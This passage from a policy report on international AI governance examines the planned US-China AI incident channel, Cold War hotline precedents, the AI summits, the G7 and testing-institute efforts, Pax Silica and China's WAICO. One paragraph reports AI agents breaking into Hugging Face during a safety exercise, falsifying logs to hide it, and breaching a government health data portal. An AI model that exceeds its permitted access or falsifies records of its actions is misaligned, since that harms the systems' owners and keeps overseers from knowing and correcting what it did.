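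The November accounts differ much more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website, contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article includes no military pledge and no reference to the dialogue or the channel. The evidence for the military understanding therefore comes from Bessent's report.

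Bessent also described it in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is far weaker, because a commander could approve an operation in the morning and leave drones to choose every target for the rest of the day. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the American administration has not explained whether approving the whole operation would be enough. More than a week after the summit, neither side had said how the understanding would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

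The 2024 nuclear statement covers much less, but it is a firmer commitment because China endorsed it. If a Chinese drone unit began selecting targets without human approval, an American diplomat could not cite a Chinese text prohibiting it.

### How an incident channel would work

The September announcements gave few details about the channel. As Arab48 noted, the White House did not name the agencies that would run it or the incidents that would require its use. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

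Chinese negotiators hoped to settle some of this in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the talks. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* puts a shared definition of "major risk" first on the agenda. The two sides would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one fails to do so.

Analysts disagree about which incidents would trigger the planned US-China AI incident channel. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that this happened during a safety exercise and that the agents falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist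 at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that unauthorised access of this kind would probably trigger the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected it to require serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Under Triolo's trigger, the countries would warn each other while an agent is still spreading, whereas under Chan's they might do so only after the damage. But a low threshold would require each country to report many embarrassing failures to its main rival, and officials would be tempted to interpret the rule narrowly. Some cases fit neither description. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

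Private companies run nearly all frontier models, and a government can tell the other side only about incidents it knows of. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Technical staff would then judge whether a report met the threshold for telling the other side. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

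Sending a message to Beijing takes seconds, so most of the delay would come before it. An American company would have to notice that its agents had left the test environment, tell the government, and wait for someone with authority to approve the call. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even 24 hours is too long for a swarm of agents that can move between networks in minutes. China's deadlines are tighter. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one.

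A warning has to help the other side without exposing the model or the weakness it exploited. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A first message could plausibly leave out the model's design and give only the network addresses the agents are using, the systems they have reached and when the operator will cut them off.

Such details would also help with a harder problem raised by Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times. He wrote that it is unclear how either capital would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A government that had launched an attack could phone to blame a runaway agent. If the intrusion stops everywhere at the minute the caller promised, the victim at least has evidence that the caller controls the system and wants to end the incident, but it still does not know who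 started it.

Early incident reports will often be wrong. If a government treats each warning as an admission of guilt, its rival will wait to send one until certain, and by then the warning may be useless. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing that sending a warning does not mean accepting blame, marking reports as suspected or confirmed, and requiring a second message that corrects or withdraws the first. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that points of contact, incident categories and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

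### Cold War designs and unanswered calls

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct link, known as the "hotline". It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages give translators time and leave a record. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Operators sent test messages around the clock.

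During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying towards the scene only to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. An AI incident channel would likewise let one side explain a visible and alarming event before the other acts on its own interpretation.

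The 2026 announcements create a channel between the United States and China but do not oblige either government to report incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union, which already had a hotline, accepted such a duty in 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, and had to try to make the weapon harmless. They also had to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of war. Because the duty covered unexplained events, neither side could wait for a complete investigation before reporting.

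The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 came from the US and Soviet navies, after years of collisions and close passes between their ships. It bars ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side, and requires several days' notice of exercises that endanger navigation. After a collision, the navies exchange information through their attachés, and delegations meet every year to go over what went wrong. The agreement does not limit the size, weapons or location of either fleet. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, partly because naval officers ran them quietly and had a professional interest in keeping their crews alive.

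The nearest equivalent for AI would be a yearly meeting of the engineers who investigate incidents. The comparison is imperfect because sailors on both ships witness a near-collision, so neither navy can deny it, whereas a company can hide an AI agent's escape from both its own government and a foreign one.

A warning can also get lost inside the country that receives it. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. An AI channel that ends at a trade ministry could fail in the same way if the ministry does not pass warnings to the people defending the networks.

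China's record with direct lines is discouraging. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the US ambassador spent hours trying to get a reply. The two defence ministries agreed to set up a dedicated line in 2008, but China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

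The equipment worked in 2023, so a better line would not have helped. Beijing has often suspended military contacts to show displeasure, for instance after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Some Chinese strategists also argue that safety arrangements encourage American ships and planes to take more risks near China's coast. AI incidents may be easier to discuss, because they do not have to involve disputed territory and either country could need help. This is untested, and the channel would need to handle small technical incidents first so that staff on both sides get used to answering.

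### Who would be at each end?

Neither country has an obvious body to run the channel. The closest American candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It has the technical staff, but its duties include evaluating adversaries' AI systems, and in 2025 it published a critical assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Chinese officials might hesitate to send it details of a failure.

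China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. This network of universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes represents the country in international discussions. It is suited to exchanging research, but it does not regulate companies and can't order one to shut down a model. Bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, have that authority. The two governments may therefore need separate channels, one between scientists for testing methods and another between permanently staffed security desks for emergencies.

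### Technical work that rivals can share

Cooperation on safety research can help a rival even if neither side intends it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall and colleagues, April 2025) examines how a joint project could advance dangerous capabilities, strengthen the rival in particular, reveal sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. It compares work on verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations, and concludes that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

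Verification research is the study of how one state could gain evidence about another's AI systems without learning their secrets. Both sides have to trust the resulting tools, which is a practical reason to build them together. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a laboratory takes before releasing a model or after losing control of one. Competing companies can follow the same steps without showing each other any code.

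Countries need to be more careful about sharing evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Two countries can safely agree that developers should test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. But exchanging the questions and answers could reveal dangerous knowledge, and exchanging the scores could show a rival how far ahead or behind it is. Bessent's plan to exchange "best practices" for testing could mean sharing the method or the results, and its risk depends on which.

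Sharing the method alone has a nuclear precedent. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the idea of coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They hoped the Soviet Union would adopt the idea, but kept the designs secret.

### What unofficial talks have added

Scientists and former officials continued to meet while the governments did not. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI systems. Among other things, a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or deceive its developers about its capabilities.

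Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its output includes a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary is useful preparation for an incident channel, because officials cannot agree on a threshold if they translate "loss of control" differently. Sisson and Chan of Brookings and Sun of Tsinghua are now advising on how the channel should work.

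It is harder to show that these meetings changed policy. Official statements on human control resemble the scientists' earlier proposals, but governments had their own reasons for making those statements. Because participants in unofficial talks cannot commit their governments, they can test ideas freely but cannot guarantee that a ministry will respond when contacted.

### Are narrow talks worth having?

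Supporters argue that a warning system is possible even between governments that distrust each other. Sun told Lim and Kok that the channel does not require strategic trust, only that both countries acknowledge they are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore called it a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities, and thought it would be easy to achieve. The theory of partial agreements supports them, because it holds that a state that explains an accident usually benefits by avoiding retaliation, unlike a state that slows its AI development alone.

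American confidence may also have made talks easier. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's belief in a US lead gives him more room to approve talks. The same belief makes a larger bargain less likely, because a side that expects to win has reason to refuse a pause. Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel there that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

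The dispute over distillation shows how little the two countries trust each other. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation groundless. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, thought the two sides could discuss distillation in later sessions. For now, the dispute gives American officials a reason to fear that anything they share about American models will help Chinese companies catch up.

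Chinese observers have the opposite fear, that the United States will talk about safety while trying to hold China back. Before the September summit, state media and commentators predicted that Washington would further tighten its controls on Chinese AI, according to Asia Times (2026). Washington did so in November with new chip restrictions. In *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan, who heads a technology institute at a Chinese state-linked think tank, accepts the need for talks and incident notices, and compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody will stop alone. But Li also argues that a responsible power should not use national security as a pretext for blocking AI supply chains. If Beijing came to see the incident channel as part of a containment policy, it could leave this line unanswered too.

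Companies have no formal role in these arrangements, although they would be the first to know of most incidents. Harjani considers this a gap and expects firms on both sides to keep seeking an advantage. Governments below the national level could supply some of the missing rules. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation with China before the federal government does. California can require reports from companies based there, but it cannot represent the United States in a crisis.

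Critics can also fairly say that the talks do not limit the AI race. Around the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Abiri proposes in Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be the first agenda item to place demands on the companies building frontier models, but Washington has so far ruled out mandatory licensing even at home.

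## What do the summits, clubs and new organisations for AI do?

Outside the treaties and the UN, governments cooperate on AI mainly through forums and clubs. A forum is a recurring meeting that includes rivals and usually produces a non-binding text. A club selects its members and gives them benefits it can deny to others. The AI summits and the meetings on military AI are forums. The G7's Hiroshima process, the international network of government testing institutes and the US-led supply-chain group Pax Silica work more like clubs, and China belongs to none of them. Chinese officials contrast their World AI Cooperation Organization with exclusive clubs, but no G7 country has joined it.

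### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who declined | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No government that attended | An international scientific report on AI safety |
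| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Published safety policies from a majority of the companies that signed a separate pledge |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China and India | The US and the UK | European investment plans and a foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the US and China | Neither of the two AI powers | More than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment |

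The host government drafts the declaration and negotiates it with the others, and each government then decides whether to endorse it. A single government cannot block the text, although it could at the UN weapons conference in Geneva. But a host that wants both the United States and China to endorse the declaration has to remove whatever either of them will not accept. The summit series also has no permanent staff to prepare meetings and follow up on promises, so each host can change the topic.

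At Bletchley, the most inclusive of the summits, governments agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also commissioned a scientific report, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to advise on its first full edition, published in January 2025. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

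The most specific promises came from companies. At the Seoul summit, 16 developers, including China's Zhipu AI, pledged to publish policies setting thresholds above which the risks from their models would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later, and by March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a policy. But each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise a company for raising them.

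Ministers in Seoul had also planned to work on common risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none. France preferred to focus on investment and public-interest uses of AI, and there was no secretariat to keep the thresholds on the agenda.

In *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, Abdel-Hameed Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, tries to explain why the United States rejected the Paris statement but accepted the one in New Delhi. He writes that the United States and Britain complained that the Paris text lacked "operational clarity" and did too little for national security. He thinks the United States also thought it could lead to supranational rules, whereas the New Delhi declaration was clearly voluntary. This explanation is incomplete, because the Paris statement was voluntary too. The Trump administration, which was three weeks old at the time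 of the Paris summit, objected to much of the language about inclusion and sustainability, so the wording may have mattered as much as any fear of binding rules.

As the number of endorsing countries grew from 28 to 86, the summits dealt less with catastrophic risk. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, concludes that the Paris and New Delhi summits turned from safety to development, innovation and investment. Barrett's theory of broad but shallow agreements predicts such a trade-off. But American policy also changed between the second and third summits, so the summits might have moved away from safety even with fewer participants.

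India's choices show that a summit declaration does little to commit a country to either the United States or China. During the New Delhi summit, India got both countries to support the same declaration and also joined Pax Silica, which leaves China out.

### The military AI meetings

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called REAIM, on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action". Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the hosts had not invited Russia.

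The second meeting, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint", which included a sentence on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. About 60 countries supported the blueprint, including the United States but not China. President Xi accepted a similar principle in Lima two months later, so China probably objected to something else in Seoul, such as the rest of the text or the venue.

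At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it. The document asked governments to keep clear chains of command, assess risks, test their systems and share information about national oversight where security allowed. The requests are modest, since a government could meet most of them with procedures its armed forces already have.

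Support fell for the military texts as they became more detailed and rose for the civilian summits as their texts became vaguer. But the change of US government explains some of the change in support in both series.

The REAIM meetings have influenced the UN more than they have changed the behaviour of the two leading powers. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed, with only Russia and North Korea voting against it. The United States had meanwhile won endorsements from more than 50 countries, but not from China or Russia, for its own political declaration on military AI. Governments that endorse the declaration promise legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

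### The Hiroshima process

The G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada, with the EU also taking part) began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when Japan chaired the group. That October, it published eleven principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test models before and after release, describe what the models can and cannot do, protect them from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content.

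The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs a reporting system for the code. A company fills in a questionnaire about its safety practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. A company can report its practices once to several governments, and outsiders can compare companies' answers. But nobody checks whether the answers are true, and a company loses little by not taking part.

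In May 2026 ministers updated the reporting system. Tanner and colleagues report that it now uses additional data sources, and that its supporters also want companies to adopt the OECD's categories for AI incidents. A month later, G7 leaders meeting in Évian, France, did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts. They had lunch with the heads of AI companies and discussed sharing information about incidents, but their clearest result on technology was on children's online safety.

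The OECD's staff run the process, so it can continue without the leaders' attention. This is useful, but it does not give the code any more force. The leaders' interest in incidents could matter more, because the US and China have not agreed on what counts as an incident for their incident channel. If the G7 adopts the OECD's categories and China uses others, a failure that Japan would report to Washington might not qualify for a warning to Beijing.

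### The network of testing institutes

After the Bletchley summit, several governments set up institutes to test advanced models. In November 2024 ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and the UK now coordinates it.

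The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute had already dropped "safety" from their names. Yao interprets the changes at the two institutes as a turn from setting guardrails towards technical standards and competition between countries. The network has always worked largely on measurement, though, so its new name describes its work fairly well.

Members need shared methods because two competent institutes can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will usually see the model fail. If another institute allows ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The institutes therefore have to agree on the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and how its answers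 are graded before they compare results.

The network has run three joint exercises:

- **A pilot in late 2024.** The American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. They covered academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages.
- **A test in ten languages in early 2025.** Singapore led nine members, without the United States, in giving two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts about subjects such as crime and privacy. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. AI graders also differed from human reviewers, and some prompts made little sense until translators adapted them to the local culture.
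- **A test of AI agents in July 2025.** Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. The organisers concentrated on how to test agents and attached less importance to the models' scores.

These exercises produced practical knowledge that no summit declaration contains. They gave evidence, for instance, that a government that tests a model only in English may miss dangerous behaviour in Telugu or Kiswahili. But the institutes did not examine an unreleased frontier model together. The most sensitive access depends on agreements between individual governments and companies, so Kenya does not gain it by belonging to the network. American and British testers examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024, and Tanner and colleagues report that the American centre made similar agreements with Google DeepMind,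 Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

China could contribute to the network's work on methods without seeing any secret results, but it has begun a separate effort. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating AI models. It issued the invitation at a UN summit in Geneva so that countries outside the American-founded network could take part.

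### Pax Silica

Pax Silica deals with the chips, minerals, energy and data centres needed to build AI. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration on securing supplies. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the UK were among the first to sign. Ten more partners joined at a second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. This brought the total to 24. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

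The EU had declined to sign in December. Yurieva, in *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, writes that it first had to settle internal disagreements with France. The European Commission then presented membership as compatible with its plans to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Yurieva doubts the two aims will be easy to combine, especially since American companies own many of the new data centres in Europe.

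Pax Silica places few obligations on its members. They agree to work together on supplies, but the declaration does not require them to buy from one another or to restrict exports to China, and it does not call on them to make their AI systems safer. Several members already control exports of chips and chipmaking machines under national laws, and could continue to do so without Pax Silica.

The main benefit planned so far is faster trade. Tanner and colleagues describe a platform that would record where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and give trusted shipments a credential, so that ports and customs offices could clear them more quickly. The State Department wants to try the system with Panama's ports and customs authorities and extend it to other members if it works. The department expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each, for a total of at most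 $150 million, whereas a single advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion.

A customs credential is a benefit that a club can deny to outsiders. It saves members time and money, and they would lose it by leaving. In the theory of partial agreements, such a benefit can hold a larger coalition together. But to restrain AI, members would need to make the credential conditional on a promise of restraint, for example by giving it only to data centres whose owners allow safety inspections. Pax Silica's members have not done this, so the club can discourage them from leaving without achieving any restraint on AI.

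Pax Silica's signatories might value reliable access to American frontier models more than faster shipping, but the group gives them no right to such access. At a July 2026 meeting of policy specialists, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said that many signatories wanted reassurance about access after the US government delayed the release of the model Fable 5. Several participants also wondered what the group had to offer without a public plan.

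The same summit produced a looser statement, the AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. The signatories support light regulation, help for entrepreneurs and private investment. Governments could sign the statement without joining Pax Silica, and it gives the Trump administration a list of countries that share its approach.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

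China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counts 12 from Asia and ten from Africa. The full list, in 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*, also includes Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

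Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the total was 38. India, which belongs to the BRICS group of emerging economies with China, Russia and Brazil, is on neither list of signatories.

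Unlike the summits and Pax Silica, WAICO is an organisation with its own legal existence, created by treaty. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is headquartered in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of President Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

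#### Who controls it?

The ministry's summary covers WAICO's aims and seat, but leaves out its organs, voting rules and funding. Those rules will determine how much control China has over the organisation. If every member has one vote, African states could outvote China with the support of some Asian states. If decisions need consensus, any member can block them. If votes depend on contributions, the largest contributor could have a veto. China has such a veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it also founded and hosts, because it holds about 26% of the votes and the most important decisions need 75%.

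A host country that pays most of the staff and provides the building can also have a large say in which projects go ahead, even without extra votes. Many of WAICO's members are poor, so China will probably have to pay much of the cost, at least at first.

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organisation on 6 November 2026, according to its published decision. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it, and that the organisation was not yet fully operational. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Its decree requires the foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of which states have joined, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной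 организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

The date when the agreement takes effect is less clear. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date of entry into force for both the agreement and the Russian decree. The date fits the decree better, because a Russian decree cannot by itself bring an international treaty into force and the first ratification had come only twenty days earlier. Until the agreement is in force, most of the 38 are signatories and not parties.

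#### What will it do?

WAICO's planned functions mostly involve spreading AI. Members would exchange technology and experience, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and training, according to Klerk.ru. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

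WAICO's aims include safety, and the official summary promises AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". But none of the functions described in these accounts involves testing frontier models, inspecting laboratories or limiting what developers may build. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reports that the draft Kazakhstan published before signing also limited cooperation to civilian purposes. If the final text keeps that wording, WAICO will not deal with military AI.

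WAICO would most likely gain a role in safety by setting standards. If its members agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and bought only models that passed, developers would have a commercial reason to comply. Most of the members' frontier developers are Chinese, so China's government would have to accept a standard that might inconvenience its own companies.

Western observers have been dismissive of WAICO. Participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise called it an exercise in "optics" without clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members. They also said it had few African members, but 13 of the 37 signatories named by the end of July are African. The Business Times' *Waico* argues that the organisation, even without formal authority, can shape how countries use AI.

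Malaysia, a founding member, already provides some evidence for that argument. Yao describes Malaysian computing services that run on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open-source models, and a national AI platform that uses models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. A country that builds its public services this way will find it convenient to follow Chinese technical standards. But Malaysia did this before WAICO existed, and non-members can download the same models. WAICO therefore has few benefits to withhold, unless China gives members cheaper computing power, training places or early access to models. This makes it more open than a club but less able to hold members to their promises.

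### Do so many bodies help or get in the way?

One argument for having many overlapping bodies is speed. Pax Silica reached 24 members in about six months, and WAICO went from a proposal to a signed treaty in a year, while the Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force more than two years after its adoption. But the faster arrangements also required less of governments. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, so governments had little reason to hesitate over it.

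Dividing the work among several groups is easier to defend than giving it all to one international body. Engineers in the institute network can improve tests without waiting for diplomats to agree on human rights, and the OECD can collect company reports while customs officials work on shipping. These groups need different experts and members. In a single body, a dispute about chips could stop the work on testing, much as a tariff dispute could now interrupt the US-China dialogue.

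A third argument is that different bodies already have similar priorities. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) collected 327 documents on AI from 2015 to 2024: 72 from the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, 85 from the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20 group of major economies. They used a language model to sort the texts by theme, checked the quotations by hand and mapped the connections between themes. All four bodies gave priority to the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy.

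Turobov and colleagues conclude that bodies with different rules can achieve the same results, which they call functional equivalence. For example, to reduce bias in AI systems, APEC supports supervised trials of new products, while the African Union wants training data that represents African cultures. The researchers infer that countries can make their governance systems work together without adopting a single set of rules.

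This evidence is weaker than the number of documents suggests. Seven ASEAN countries belong to APEC, and the African Union has had a seat in the G20 since 2023, so some of the agreement comes from the same governments repeating themselves. Bodies that share a theme can also disagree on policy. The African Union wants countries to control their own data, while APEC wants data to cross borders freely, and a company may be unable to satisfy both. None of the ten themes is specifically about preventing accidents with frontier models or slowing their development.

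J.P. Singh of George Mason University reaches a similar conclusion from national policies. His article *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026) describes a computer analysis of the AI strategies that more than 70 countries have published since 2016. The strategies of EU countries resemble one another, as do those of Latin American countries, and Spain appears in both groups. Singh takes this as a sign that governments learn from each other even without a formal agreement. The similarities could also arise because similar countries face similar problems, since the method compares words and cannot show who copied whom.

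In Singh's analysis, the United States and China resemble neither each other nor any of the other 70 countries. Those 70 can make a lot of progress without them on rules for schools or farming, but far less on frontier AI, because the United States and China hold most of the computing power.

#### Choosing a friendly venue

Critics worry about forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the desired answer. The United States opposed the UN's scientific panel and rejected the Paris statement, then gathered 34 countries behind its own AI Opportunity Partnership. China supports the UN but also built WAICO. In 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries warned against fragmented and duplicated AI governance and wanted the UN at its centre. A year later, six BRICS members (China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia) helped to found WAICO.

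Chinese officials say that WAICO will support the UN's work. It may, because the UN has little money for training and equipment and WAICO could provide some. But if the UN's Global Dialogue proposed rules that China disliked, China could now take the subject to WAICO in Shanghai. The United States has the same option in Washington. Each country therefore has less reason to compromise in a forum that includes both.

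#### Duplicated work

In the summer of 2026, governments could attend the G7 summit, the UN Global Dialogue, two other UN technology meetings in Geneva, the Shanghai conference and a series of APEC meetings, all within about six weeks. A large foreign ministry can send a different team to each, but a small one may have only one official who follows AI, who will miss most of the meetings or attend them unprepared. Poor countries can therefore lose influence as the number of venues grows, even if they have seats at more of them.

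Two major scientific reports, one begun at Bletchley and the other written by the UN panel, also cover many of the same topics, and Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both. This duplication may be useful. Participants in the meeting described by Tanner and colleagues thought the reports had helped bodies with different members agree on which risks matter. A government that distrusts a British-led report may accept the same finding from a panel whose members the General Assembly approved.

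Duplicated testing is harder to justify if the two sides do not compare methods. An American institute and a Chinese one could test the same open-weight model but give it different numbers of attempts. They could then disagree about whether it can help with a cyberattack, and in an emergency neither government would have time to find out why.

#### Two blocs?

Yurieva sees three possible outcomes: the EU stays in Pax Silica while building up its own technology, the world divides into American and Chinese camps, or more countries form regional alternatives. Several participants in the July meeting feared a division into two camps. Yao warns that technology alliances and diverging standards raise costs for smaller countries and reduce their choices.

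The membership lists look like two camps. No G7 or EU country was among WAICO's founders, and China and Russia are outside Pax Silica. Kazakhstan is the clearest exception. Its minister for artificial intelligence, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the American-led AI Opportunity Partnership, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. Three weeks after the Washington summit, he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica, so it belongs to the main projects of both the United States and China.

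One country is on both lists, which shows that a government can join both but not that many will. Southeast Asia offers somewhat better evidence. Seven ASEAN countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, have signed the WAICO agreement, while Singapore has joined Pax Silica. All eight still meet in ASEAN, which Turobov and colleagues describe as working with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that no power dominates. Clubs can also admit former outsiders, as the satellite consortium Intelsat did.

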